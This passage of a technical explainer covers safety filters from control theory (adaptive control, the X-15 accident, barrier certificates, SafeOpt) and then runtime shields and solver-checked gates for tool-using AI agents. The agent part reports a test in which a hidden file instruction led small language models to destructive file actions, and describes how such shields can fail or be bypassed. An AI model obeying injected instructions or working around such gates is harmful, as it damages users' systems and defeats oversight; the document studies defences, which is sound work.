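| What the designer must know | The model and disturbance set for every state in the region | The same along each plan, plus an end set and a first valid plan | How the system behaves under the backup, and where the backup is safe |
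| Computing cost | Very high before use, low afterwards | An optimisation problem at every step | One or a few simulations at every step |
| Conservatism | The least possible for the given disturbances, if solved exactly | Depends on the horizon and end set | Depends on how good the backup is |
| Typical way the guarantee fails | The horizon is too short, or a neural network marks unsafe states as safe | A disturbance takes the system to a state with no valid plan | The real manoeuvre differs from the predicted one |

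For a system with up to about four state variables, it is usually practical to solve the game exactly, and doing so gives the controller the most freedom. A predictive filter suits larger systems that have enough computing power on board and a simple final state, such as a standstill. A backup controller is the easiest to verify because engineers need to study only one manoeuvre, which matters when a regulator has to approve it.

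Designers can also move gradually from one method to another by adding manoeuvres to the backup system. Each one gives the monitor another possible escape path, so it can wait longer before it intervenes. Early flight data from LeClair and colleagues suggest that a light aircraft with several escape paths may not need to pull up nearly as hard as engineers had thought.

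## Adaptation that keeps a proof

The filters in the last two sections rely on a fixed description of the plant. A designer who is unsure how well the brakes work has to assume the worst, so the car keeps the same long distance even after months of evidence that the brakes are better than assumed. A system can use such evidence and keep its proof if learning only rules out possibilities that the proof already covers.

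Suppose engineers know that full braking gives a constant deceleration, a, between 3 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car must keep at least 20²/(2 × 3) = 66.7 metres from the obstacle. On a clear stretch of the same road, the car brakes fully for one second, and its measured speed falls from 20 to 15 m/s. Each measurement is accurate to within 0.25 m/s, so the true fall was between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s. This proves that a is at least 4.5 m/s², so 44.4 metres is enough.

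In general, let A(t) be the set of values still possible at step t, and M(t+1) the set of values consistent with the next measurement. The update is

A(t+1) = A(t) ∩ M(t+1)

If the true value is in the first set and the limits on measurement error hold, it stays in every later set. The lowest value in the set never falls, so the required distance never grows. A car that was far enough away under the old bound therefore still is under the new one, and it can switch to the new bound at any moment. The table shows three stages for a car whose true braking deceleration is 4.8 m/s², which stops it in 41.7 metres.

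| Stage | Possible values of a (m/s²) | Distance kept at 20 m/s | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 3 to 8 | 66.7 m | 25.0 m |
| After a gentle test | 3.8 to 7 | 52.6 m | 11.0 m |
| After a full-braking test | 4.5 to 5.5 | 44.4 m | 2.8 m |

The filter has to use the worst remaining value of a, not the best estimate. After the full-braking test the best estimate is 5 m/s², which would let the car wait until it was 40 metres from the obstacle before braking. If a were really 4.5 m/s², the car would then hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

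If grip can change, the set of possible values has to widen again between measurements. Suppose *a* can fall by at most 0.1 m/s² each second. Ten seconds after the test, the guaranteed value is 3.5 m/s² and the required distance has grown to more than 57 metres. The filter has to allow for that growth from the start, for instance by treating the current bound as part of the state.

### The X-15

Early adaptive controllers adjusted themselves without any such proof. Engineers developed them for aircraft, which respond so differently at different speeds and altitudes that no single setting suits a whole flight. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe the "MIT rule" of 1958, which changes a setting θ in whatever direction reduces the square of the tracking error e:

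dθ/dt = −k·e·∂e/∂θ

Engineers soon found that this rule could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement.

The X-15 was a rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain (how strongly it reacted to errors). Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that it raised the gain until signs of instability appeared and then lowered it. It found its limit much like the driver who drops back after near misses. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the two with fixed gains.

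On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight. At about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, so designers had assumed it would be safe in all flight conditions (NASA, 2015). *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

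The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth between their limits as fast as they could move. After another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up, and Adams died. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr attribute the break-up to the structural loads from this oscillation. The MH-96 was already known to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum.

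The controller was one cause among several. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the first malfunctions appeared. They also conclude that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Adaptive flight control otherwise has a good record. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called this the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with such a system.

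Mathematical analysis could have exposed the danger. Orr told NASA that a classical technique for predicting oscillations explains the behaviour, and that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the MH-96 in a simulation and compared it with a modern adaptive controller whose stability they could prove. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The MH-96 lost control, while the modern design recovered and finished the manoeuvre. They conclude that such controllers would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe, which goes further than their evidence. The simulation used a chosen fault instead of the real one, did not reproduce the recovery from the spin, and left out the confusion in the cockpit and on the ground. The proof also assumes that the designer knows the limits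 of the control surfaces and the general form that damage can take.

### Proofs that left out part of the machine

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had replaced the MIT rule with rules derived from Lyapunov functions and proved that the resulting systems were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the number of variables in the plant's internal dynamics. They also assumed that the designer knew the relative degree, which is how many times one has to differentiate the output before the action appears. For the car, the relative degree is one if the output is speed and two if it is distance.

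Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues objected in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that no real machine meets these assumptions. Every machine has fast behaviour that the model omits, such as slight flexing of its structure, and picks up disturbances such as the 60-hertz hum of the electricity supply.

Their analysis shows how these two facts can combine to cause instability. The adaptation rule changes each setting at a rate proportional to a signal in the loop multiplied by the error. Suppose that the signal contains c·sin(ωt) and the error contains a·sin(ωt), where a is now just the size of the error. Their product is

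ac·sin²(ωt)

which is never negative and averages ac/2. The setting therefore drifts steadily in one direction instead of settling. With c = 1 and a hum of only a = 0.01, it drifts by 0.005 a second, or 5 in about 17 minutes. As the gain grows, it excites the dynamics that the model left out. At some frequency these delay the response by half a cycle, so each correction pushes the wrong way and the oscillation feeds itself.

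Rohrs and colleagues concluded that physical systems controlled by these algorithms would eventually become unstable. The stability theorems for the algorithms were correct, but they covered a class of plants that included no real machine. In a note to the 1985 journal version, the editor mentioned that the paper had already prompted years of discussion.

Researchers responded by changing the adaptation rules or by requiring commands varied enough to keep the estimates accurate. One remedy is projection, which keeps each setting within a range the designer fixes in advance. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that standard adaptive control with projection keeps a simple plant's signals bounded, whatever the command, for a class of omitted dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. The hum can still push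 a setting to the end of its range.

NASA took a similarly cautious approach with its Space Launch System rocket, adding a simple adaptive component to a fixed-gain controller. The component strengthens the controller's response when tracking errors are large and weakens it when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013, NASA tested it on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 launch-like trajectories.

### How much uncertainty feedback can handle

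A cleverer learning rule might seem able to do without prior bounds altogether. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, proved that no rule can. They studied a plant with one output y, one action u and a disturbance w:

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

The function f is completely unknown. The disturbance is bounded, but the controller doesn't have the bound. The controller may remember everything and use any rule at all, with no limit on computing power. The only prior knowledge is a number L that limits how steep f can be over long distances. Roughly, there is some constant c such that

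|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| + c

for all x and y. Xie and Guo proved that one controller can keep the output bounded for every such function if

L < 3/2 + √2 ≈ 2.91

If L is at or above this value, every controller fails for some function in the class, and the output grows without limit.

Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* describes the controller that succeeds below the threshold. The controller finds the past output closest to the present one, treats f as having the same value at both, and steers the next output toward the middle of the range of outputs so far.

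A short calculation, which ignores c and the disturbance, shows where the threshold comes from. Let R(t) be the width of the range of outputs up to step t, and suppose the latest output widened it by R(t) − R(t−1). The closest earlier output is that far away, so the controller's estimate of f is wrong by at most L times that distance. The next output therefore lands at most L·(R(t) − R(t−1)) from the middle of the range, and the edge is R(t)/2 from the middle. In the worst case,

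R(t+1) = R(t) + L·(R(t) − R(t−1)) − R(t)/2

If the range grows by the same factor z at each step, then

z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0

This has real solutions only if (L + ½)² ≥ 4L. For growth factors above 1, that means L ≥ 3/2 + √2. Below this threshold, the output must eventually return to the range.

Suppose the latest output widened the range by 4 units, to 10. With L = 2, the next output is at most 8 units from the middle, which is 3 beyond the edge. If it lands there, the range becomes 13 units wide, and the output after that is at most 6 units from its middle, inside the edge at 6.5. With L = 4, the range could grow from 10 units to 21 and then to 54.5.

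More prior knowledge raises the threshold. If f has a known symmetry, so that its value at y also gives its value at −y, the threshold rises to 4. Even below the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that the output stays bounded, and the output may swing widely before it settles. A designer who needs it to stay within a particular limit has to assume more.

The threshold is lower for plants with more variables. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proved that there is an exact threshold for each number of variables. It is at least 1.4 for two variables, below 1.141 for 100 and below 1.02 for 1,000, and it approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. At or above the threshold, a controller can fail even with no disturbances. A controller that starts with no formula for a plant with many variables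 can therefore cope only if the plant hardly magnifies differences.

Most engineers have a formula for f, but even then feedback can't always guarantee stability. Guo's survey also covers plants where f is known except for one constant multiplier and the noise is random. If f grows like the bth power of the output, feedback can stabilise the plant when b is below 4. When b is 4 or more, every controller has some chance of failing, because small errors in the estimated multiplier grow faster than new data can correct them.

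The interval between decisions also limits how much uncertainty feedback can handle. If the unknown part of a continuous plant grows at most L times as fast as the state, and decisions are h seconds apart, a stabilising controller exists when L·h is below log 4 (about 1.39) and none exists when L·h is above 7.53. At ten decisions a second, feedback can therefore handle any L up to about 13.9 per second and none above 75.3. Guo left the range in between as an open question.

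### Adaptive barriers

Taylor and Ames introduced adaptive control barrier functions in 2020, for plants whose equations are known apart from some constants. A boat near a rock gives a simple example. Let x be its distance from the rock, u the speed its motor gives it away from the rock, and θ an unknown constant current, so that

dx/dt = u + θ

The controller has an estimate of the current, θ̂, with error e = θ − θ̂. Instead of protecting x directly, the proof protects

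H = x − e²/(2γ)

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose the estimate falls at the rate γ. The error then rises at the rate γ, and

dH/dt = u + θ − e = u + θ̂

The unknown current has cancelled out, so a filter that keeps u at or above −θ̂ prevents H from falling. If H starts at or above zero, x can never become negative, and the boat never hits the rock.

The designer still needs a bound on the initial error, because H has to start at or above zero. If the current is between −1 and 1 m/s, the first estimate is 0, and γ is 0.1, then the boat must start at least 5 metres from the rock.

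The estimate in this example becomes more pessimistic instead of approaching the true current, and after 20 seconds it would assume a current of 2 m/s towards the rock, twice the worst possible. Projection can hold it at −1 m/s, and the proof still works because the true current is never worse than that. But a filter that assumed −1 m/s from the start would be simpler and wouldn't need the 5 metres. Adaptation becomes worthwhile when measurements also narrow the range of possible currents, as in the braking example. Lopez, Slotine and How combined adaptation with this narrowing soon afterwards. They also let the boat, in effect, approach the rock as long as it slows down in time, as in the ordinary barrier condition.

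A probabilistic bound can replace the fixed range. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulated a car on roads with low and uncertain grip. Their controller uses measurements to update a probability distribution over the grip. At each step it chooses an action that keeps the expected chance of staying safe over a set period above a level the user picks.

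That chance is an average over the controller's beliefs. If the controller assigns 1 per cent probability to ice and would certainly crash on ice but nowhere else, its calculated chance of safety is 99 per cent, even when the road is icy. The theorem holds for any sequence of beliefs, even badly mistaken ones, so the guarantee is only as good as the initial beliefs and the rule for updating them. A language model can write both from the user's instructions. Wang and colleagues have the model revise both between runs, using the results, which can correct a user's mistake but only after the car has driven with it.

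### Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

Sometimes the unknown is a whole curve rather than a few constants. Suppose engineers want to tune a drone controller's gain without ever letting the drone come too close to a wall. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts from a setting known to be safe and works outwards.

A simple version needs only a limit on how fast the safety margin can change with the gain. If the drone clears the wall by at least 4 centimetres at a gain of 1.0, and the clearance changes by at most 10 centimetres per unit of gain, every gain from 0.6 to 1.4 is safe. If a test at 1.3 then shows a clearance of at least 5 centimetres, the safe range extends to 1.8. Each step uses the same smoothness argument that earlier gave stopping distances at untried speeds.

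SafeOpt also uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the clearance at every untried setting and gives each prediction an uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested settings. The algorithm tries a setting only if the pessimistic end of its prediction is safe. Among the settings that pass this test, it picks uncertain ones that might turn out best or enlarge the safe range.

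SafeOpt guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every test in the run is safe. This requires at least one safe setting to start from and limits on the measurement noise. The designer must also set a bound beforehand on how irregular the unknown curve can be. Because SafeOpt never crosses unsafe settings, it may miss a better region beyond them.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used the approach to tune a real quadrotor, and in 2017 they extended it to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Their algorithm begins with a controller that is safe near a target state. It learns a Gaussian process model of the plant and uses a Lyapunov function to find the region from which the controller can provably return to the target. It explores only within that region, which grows as the model improves. In simulation, it trained a neural network to balance a pendulum without letting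 it fall.

### One model for safety, another for performance

Learning-based predictive control avoids much of this difficulty by keeping learning out of the safety proof. In the version Aswani and colleagues published in 2013, the controller uses two models. The first is fixed, and every plan must be safe under this model for all disturbances in a specified set. The second is learned from data, and the controller uses it only to choose the best of the safe plans.

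For the car, the fixed model would cover braking decelerations from 3 to 8 m/s², and the car would keep a distance of 66.7 metres. The learned model might predict that the brakes usually give 6.5 m/s² and help plan smoother or more economical braking within that limit. If the prediction is wrong, the ride is less comfortable, but the car still stops in time. The learned model can be an unverified neural network because the proof doesn't use it.

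The only prior assumption is that the fixed model and its disturbance set cover the real plant. Learning then improves performance but leaves the car as cautious as before. To shorten the 66.7 metres, the designer also has to narrow the disturbance set.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) discusses safe policy improvement, which applies a similar principle to updating a learned policy, the rule a system uses to choose actions. The system keeps every model consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it is provably an improvement under all of them. This guarantees that the new policy performs no worse than a baseline, which ensures safety only if the baseline is safe and the performance measure accounts for safety. Delgrange notes that these methods need a great deal of data and do not yet scale to general settings.

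Delgrange also gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. A verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data about it, whatever the model predicts.

### Learned certificates

Learning can also help find a barrier, which is the hardest part of the proof. A neural network can represent many more shapes than the polynomials described earlier. Engineers train it to meet the three conditions for a barrier certificate at sampled states.

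At that point the barrier has met the conditions only at the sampled points, so it is not yet verified. A solver then searches the whole region for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, the engineers add that counterexample to the training data, retrain the network and run the solver again. The loop ends when the solver proves that no counterexample exists. FOSSIL, a software tool from 2021, works this way.

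The solvers are programs that decide whether a set of equations and inequalities has any solution. Their proof covers infinitely many states at once, and it holds whether the candidate came from a network, a person or a guess, just as the barrier filter works with any driver.

But the loop may never end. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) point out in *BarrierBench* that no algorithm can decide safety for all systems of this kind, even if the systems are very simple. Delgrange adds that neural certificates typically need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need complete, differentiable equations, or do not scale to large problems.

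### Language models that propose barriers

*BarrierBench* is a set of 100 systems with one to eight variables. For 68 of them, the solution must include a controller as well as a barrier. Taheri and colleagues use a language model in place of the neural network. The model receives a system's equations and an example of a similar solved problem, and writes a formula. A program tests the formula on 5,000 sampled points and rejects it if any point breaks a condition. If the formula passes, a solver tries to prove that it meets the conditions. Formulas that fail go back to the language model, which has up to 25 attempts in five rounds.

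| | Claude Sonnet 4 | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with no example or feedback | 41 | 17 |
| Full procedure | 90 | 46 |

Both models are now well behind the best available, so these figures probably understate what language models can do. They also don't isolate the effect of the solver's feedback, because the full procedure allowed many more attempts. With an example to work from, Claude solved 49 problems at the first attempt, only eight more than without one. It solved another 14 by revising its answers in the first round and 27 in later rounds.

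One of the smaller problems shows why the solver is necessary. The system has two variables and moves in steps, and each step shrinks the distance from the origin to a hundredth. The starting states fill a rectangle with its far corner at (0.4, 0.55), and the nearest unsafe state is (0.45, 0.6). The language model proposed

B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5

This is valid, because x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.4625 in the starting states and at least 0.5625 in the unsafe ones.

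If the model had written 0.46 instead of 0.5, the formula would fail in a corner of the starting rectangle that makes up about one part in 38,000 of its area. The procedure draws 1,500 of its 5,000 points from the starting states. If it draws them evenly, it has a 96 per cent chance of missing that corner and passing the faulty formula. A solver would find the error at once. Sampling is even weaker with more variables. The procedure draws 2,000 points from the whole state space, and in eight dimensions a grid of 2,000 points has fewer than three along each axis.

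The ten problems Claude failed to solve involve complicated combinations of trigonometric and exponential functions. Claude found no suitable formula for some. For others, the solver ran out of time or could not determine whether a proposed barrier was correct, so a correct barrier might still not count as verified.

When a solver cannot handle a function, the procedure may replace it with a polynomial approximation. The proof then applies to the original system only if it accounts for the approximation error. Some of the problems are easier than real ones because they place no limit on the controls. In one system with four variables, the language model's controller can apply inputs of any size in every direction.

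A verified barrier can stay in use while the system learns. If a solver has proved the car's barrier for every deceleration from 3 to 8 m/s², the same proof covers the narrower range from 4.5 to 5.5. The car can keep using that barrier while a network or language model looks for a less cautious one. Before the car switches, the solver has to verify the new barrier, and the car's current state has to lie inside the new safe set. The state always does if the new barrier comes from the stopping-distance formula, because better brakes only enlarge the set. A barrier from a network may protect a differently shaped region, so the software has to check the current state each time. If the search fails or the solver runs out of time, the car keeps using the old barrier.

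## Certificates for AI agents that use tools

The barriers in the last section came from equations for the machine under control. Nobody has useful equations for what a language model will do next, but a safety filter doesn't need them. The proof for the car's filter covered every possible driver because it used only the behaviour of the car. An agent that runs commands, moves files and makes payments can have similar protection if engineers treat the language model as an unknown driver and the software around it as the machine under control.

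Software changes in separate steps, so its safety filter is a shield, the usual name for a filter on discrete actions. To build a classical shield, the designer lists the states and, for each action, every state it might lead to. They start with the set of unsafe states, add any state where every available action might lead into the set, and repeat until the set stops growing. The shield then allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie outside the set. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a shield prevents all harm and never blocks an agent that was already safe.

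A classical shield also blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to harm, which may leave the agent with few actions to choose from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposed allowing actions whose risk is close enough to that of the safest one available. But small risks add up over a task, and Heck and colleagues give an example where the combined risk of two permitted actions exceeds the overall limit.

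### From a transcript to a few facts

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, designed a shield that limits the total risk over a whole task. An agent's natural state is its entire transcript, which keeps growing. They replace it with a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is in a protected folder and whether an irreversible call has already run. Three predicates give at most eight states. The actions are types of tool call, and the method makes four assumptions about them:

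- **The predicates capture the relevant history.** Given the predicates and the call, the rest of the transcript adds no information about the next state. This makes the system a Markov chain, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the chosen call.
- **Harm is permanent.** An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there.
- **Stopping is safe.** A special action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task. It is available in every state.
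- **The software responds to the call and not to the caller.** A file system deletes a file in the same way whichever model asks.

### Probabilities from logs

For each pair of state and call, the designer lists every state that could come next, and the logs show how often each one did. The observed frequencies will differ somewhat from the true probabilities, so the method surrounds them with a confidence set, which contains all the probabilities within a certain distance. For n logged uses of a call with k ≥ 2 possible outcomes, R pairs in total and an allowed error chance of δ, that distance is

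β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)·R/δ))

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the confidence sets contain the true probabilities for all R pairs at once. If k = 3, R = 100, n = 4,000 and δ = 0.05, the distance β is about 0.07. Because β adds up the differences over all outcomes, the true probability of a harmful outcome can exceed its estimate by at most half of β, or about 0.034.

Suppose 4,000 uses of a call caused no harm, but harm is listed as a possible outcome. The shield then has to allow for harm in up to 3.4 per cent of uses, whereas the rule of three would give 0.075 per cent for a single call. The shield's formula is looser mainly because it allows the same error for a rare outcome as for a common one. Lowering its bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 4.7 million logged uses, so the method suits modest targets better than very strict ones.

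Agents choose their calls based on earlier results, which complicates the statistics. For example, if an agent stops using a command after its first error, the number of recorded uses depends on the outcomes. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n before looking at the logs and use exactly the first n outcomes for each pair. If a pair has fewer than n recorded outcomes, the method allows any probabilities over the listed outcomes.

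This last rule covers the untried sweep command from the earlier example. If the designer lists losing the backup as a possible outcome, the method has to assume that any use of sweep might cause it, so the shield forbids the command. This protection depends on the designer's list rather than the logs, so if the list omits that outcome, the shield may allow sweep.

### Planning for the worst controller

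Let Vₖ(s) be an upper bound on the chance of harm within the next k calls from state s. It is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In every other state V₀ is 0, and

Vₖ(s) = max_a max_q Σ q(s′)·Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here a ranges over the permitted calls, q over the probabilities in the confidence set, and the sum over the possible next states s′. Unlike the controller in the reachability game described earlier, the controller here is an unknown language model that might pick the worst permitted call every time, so both maximisations are worst cases. Restricting which calls are permitted is therefore the only protection.

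For the call that might cause harm in 3.4 per cent of uses, the bound is 3.4 per cent if the agent can make it once and about 30 per cent if it can make it ten times. With a limit of 5 per cent for the whole task, a shield could permit the call once, but the designer would have to add a predicate that records whether the agent has already made it.

The procedure for building the shield starts by permitting everything. While the bound for the whole task is above the limit, it forbids one call in one state at a time, giving priority to calls whose removal reduces risk a lot and which an agent working towards the goal would rarely need. At worst, the shield ends up permitting only HALT, which is safe but useless. Baheri and Wei do not claim that the shield is the least restrictive possible.

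Heck and colleagues proved that, when some risk is acceptable, no shield can both guarantee safety and never block a safe agent. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two jobs an agent gets. Each job has a safe method and a method that always causes harm, and the overall chance of harm must be at most 50 per cent. An agent meets this limit if it would use the harmful method on only one job, but not if it would use it on both. The shield observes only the job that came up, so it must either block some safe agents or let an unsafe one through.

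The agent can avoid this difficulty by declaring its plans. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget, which it must divide among the possible next states before it acts. In the coin example, it would have to assign all the risk to one job before the toss. The paper proves that this shield permits exactly the policies that are safe under all the probabilities in the confidence set.

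### Why the model can change

Baheri and Wei's theorem gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the logs, any controller that acts only through the shield has at most the stated chance of causing harm. The bound covers the whole task, not just each step.

The recursion assumes the worst possible choices and contains nothing about a particular language model, so a company can replace the model without recomputing the certificate, as long as the software, tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead learns a Markov chain of the agent's own behaviour from its past runs, also with a PAC guarantee. A new model may behave differently, so that chain would have to be learned again. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no other work on probabilistic safety among the studies it included.

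The fourth assumption can fail when people are part of the plant. If an agent needs a person's confirmation before changing a file, a more persuasive model may get that confirmation more often. The old logs would then understate how often the agent reaches states where it can do damage.

### A grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with an unsafe block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. Moves went astray 16 per cent of the time. Using logs of 12,000 runs and a limit of 0.10, they built a shield with a certified risk of 0.072. The true risk with the worst possible controller was 0.009, so the certified risk was a valid upper bound but eight times the true figure. They then repeated the process on 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

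The shield was cautious, forbidding 50.5 per cent of the available state–action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5 per cent if the method could have used all the logged data instead of only the first n outcomes. Recomputing the same shield's certificate from a larger set of 120,000 runs lowered it to 0.023.

In the second test, an agent in a simulated file system had to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to a production file. The agent could cause harm by changing permissions too early and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never did either, so a guard that learned only from incidents would have had nothing to learn from. The table compares five shields built from these logs, with a risk limit of 5 per cent.

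| Shield | Certified risk | Harm with an adversarial controller | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimates as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimates | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed the task 99 per cent of the time with every shield. The first shield failed because it assigned zero probability to hazards that had never occurred. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise found that shields based on exact estimates can violate their safety limit.

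Baheri and Wei's shield needed to forbid only about four of the 96 pairs. Its certified risk of zero suggests that the remaining calls had almost no way to lead to harm through the listed outcomes. If so, the result of this test depended more on the designer's lists than on the estimated probabilities.

### Seven controllers

In the third test, Baheri and Wei had language models control the same file system. They compared seven controllers: three small Qwen2.5 models, each at two randomness settings, and the original scripted agent. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to do something destructive. Without the shield, the share of runs in which a controller caused harm ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent. With the shield, no controller caused harm in any of the 1,050 runs. By the rule of three, the average rate of harm could still be as high as 0.29 per cent,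 and the rate for any one controller as high as 2 per cent.

The shield was built from the scripted agent's logs and could not recognise hostile text. Without the shield, at the less random setting, the largest model followed the hidden instruction to a harmful end in 31 of 39 attacked runs. The shield blocked only the destructive calls, and the model completed its task in 55.3 per cent of runs with or without the shield.

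The shield raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. The model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation, but when the shield blocked that call and asked for another, it went back and got the confirmation. Logs recorded without a shield could not have shown this improvement. *What Can Be Enforced?* notes that, in general, blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so such logs may not show how a gate will affect safety and usefulness. The smallest model, at the less random setting, kept proposing the forbidden call and never completed the task.

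These models are small and much less capable than current ones. The theorem applies to stronger models too, but a stronger model may be better at finding a tool call with an effect the designer forgot to list.

### Predicates and lists

The certificate depends most on the assumption that the predicates capture all the relevant history. Logs can disprove this assumption. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as the present one. They found no sign of this in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the predicate that recorded confirmation, the test flagged four of seven pairs.

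But a clean result doesn't show that the predicates are sufficient. The test covers only situations in the logs, and it looks back only one step. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, there was too little data to test even one pair on the grid. If an email is harmful because of a secret the agent read 20 calls earlier, and no predicate records it, the test could easily miss the problem.

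The theorem can allow for some missing history, but this can greatly increase the certified risk. If history can shift the outcome probabilities by a distance of η, the certified risk for a task of T calls rises by up to Tη/2. With ten calls and η = 0.08, the largest difference in the file-system logs, the increase could be as much as 0.4, while the certificate's limit is 0.05. A difference of 0.08 can easily arise by chance, so it is not evidence of a fault. But to keep the increase within 0.01, the designer would have to justify a value of η no higher than 0.002, and these logs are far too small for that.

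The lists of outcomes have the same weakness, because a list can be incomplete even if every result in the logs so far was on it. A single unexpected result proves that it is incomplete. Adding outcomes to a list is always safe, since it only makes the shield more cautious. An engineer can work out the outcomes of a simple command from its code, but a complete list for a call that runs a program the agent has just written would have to include almost anything the computer can do.

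### Approvals that run out

A yes-or-no predicate such as "has approval" may stay true after the agent has used the approval, so one approval could authorise two software releases. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, prevent this with a Petri net, a model in which actions use up and produce marks. Each approval is one mark and each release uses one up, so the number of releases can never exceed the number of approvals. Their guarantee involves no probabilities and holds for every sequence of proposals. It assumes that the net tracks the real system accurately and that nothing bypasses the gate.

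The gate can refuse a proposed call but not a call's result or a person's decision, so its rules must be safe whatever those turn out to be. This requirement exposed a design fault in an example agent that releases software. A release that can't be stopped once it has started may go live after an incident has led the company to freeze all releases. Gu and Zhu's analysis showed that a safe process needs a second step that the gate can still refuse.

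They also found that refusing as little as possible at each moment can lead to more refusals overall, because a blocked agent tries again and each attempt requires another run of the model. In the release example, if the chance that the agent asks for an early release once the tests are finished is above 43/60, or about 72 per cent, requiring the security scan before the tests causes less interruption than leaving the order free.

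### Actions that must satisfy axioms

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids probabilities. The agent has to express each action in a fixed format, such as a transfer with an amount. A program translates the action into a logical formula, and a solver checks the formula against the current state and a set of human-written axioms. The system carries out the action only if the solver finds no contradiction.

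In the main example, an agent may transfer up to 500 units a day, and only someone with a high privilege level may change that limit. An attacker might try to get around it by splitting 600 units into three transfers of 200. Because the state includes the running total, the solver rejects the third transfer, which would bring the total to 600. A gate that checked each transfer separately would allow all three.

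The proof is by induction, like those for invariant sets. The starting state satisfies the axioms, an approved action leads to another state that satisfies them, and a blocked action changes nothing. Every state the agent can reach therefore satisfies the axioms, whatever actions the language model outputs. The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot alter the axioms or bypass the check, and each action has exactly the effects given by its formula.

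The formula must also determine the next state completely, because the solver searches only for an outcome consistent with the action and the axioms. Suppose a transfer of 490 units carries a fee of 0 to 20 units, and the formula does not specify the fee. The check would succeed because the fee could be zero, but the real total might be 510. A safer check would search for an outcome that breaks an axiom and approve the transfer only if none exists, as the solvers for barrier functions do. In Wu and colleagues' examples, each action has only one possible outcome, so both checks give the same result.

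In tests of the transfer task with five language models, the solver's decisions were always correct. Rules that checked each transfer separately were right only half the time with four of the models, and a language model acting as judge was right 43 to 100 per cent of the time. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, not counting the time the agent needed to write the action in the required format. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a measure of general security. They acknowledge that the proof rules out violations of the stated axioms but not unsafe behaviour that no axiom covers.

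### When a rule needs a judgement

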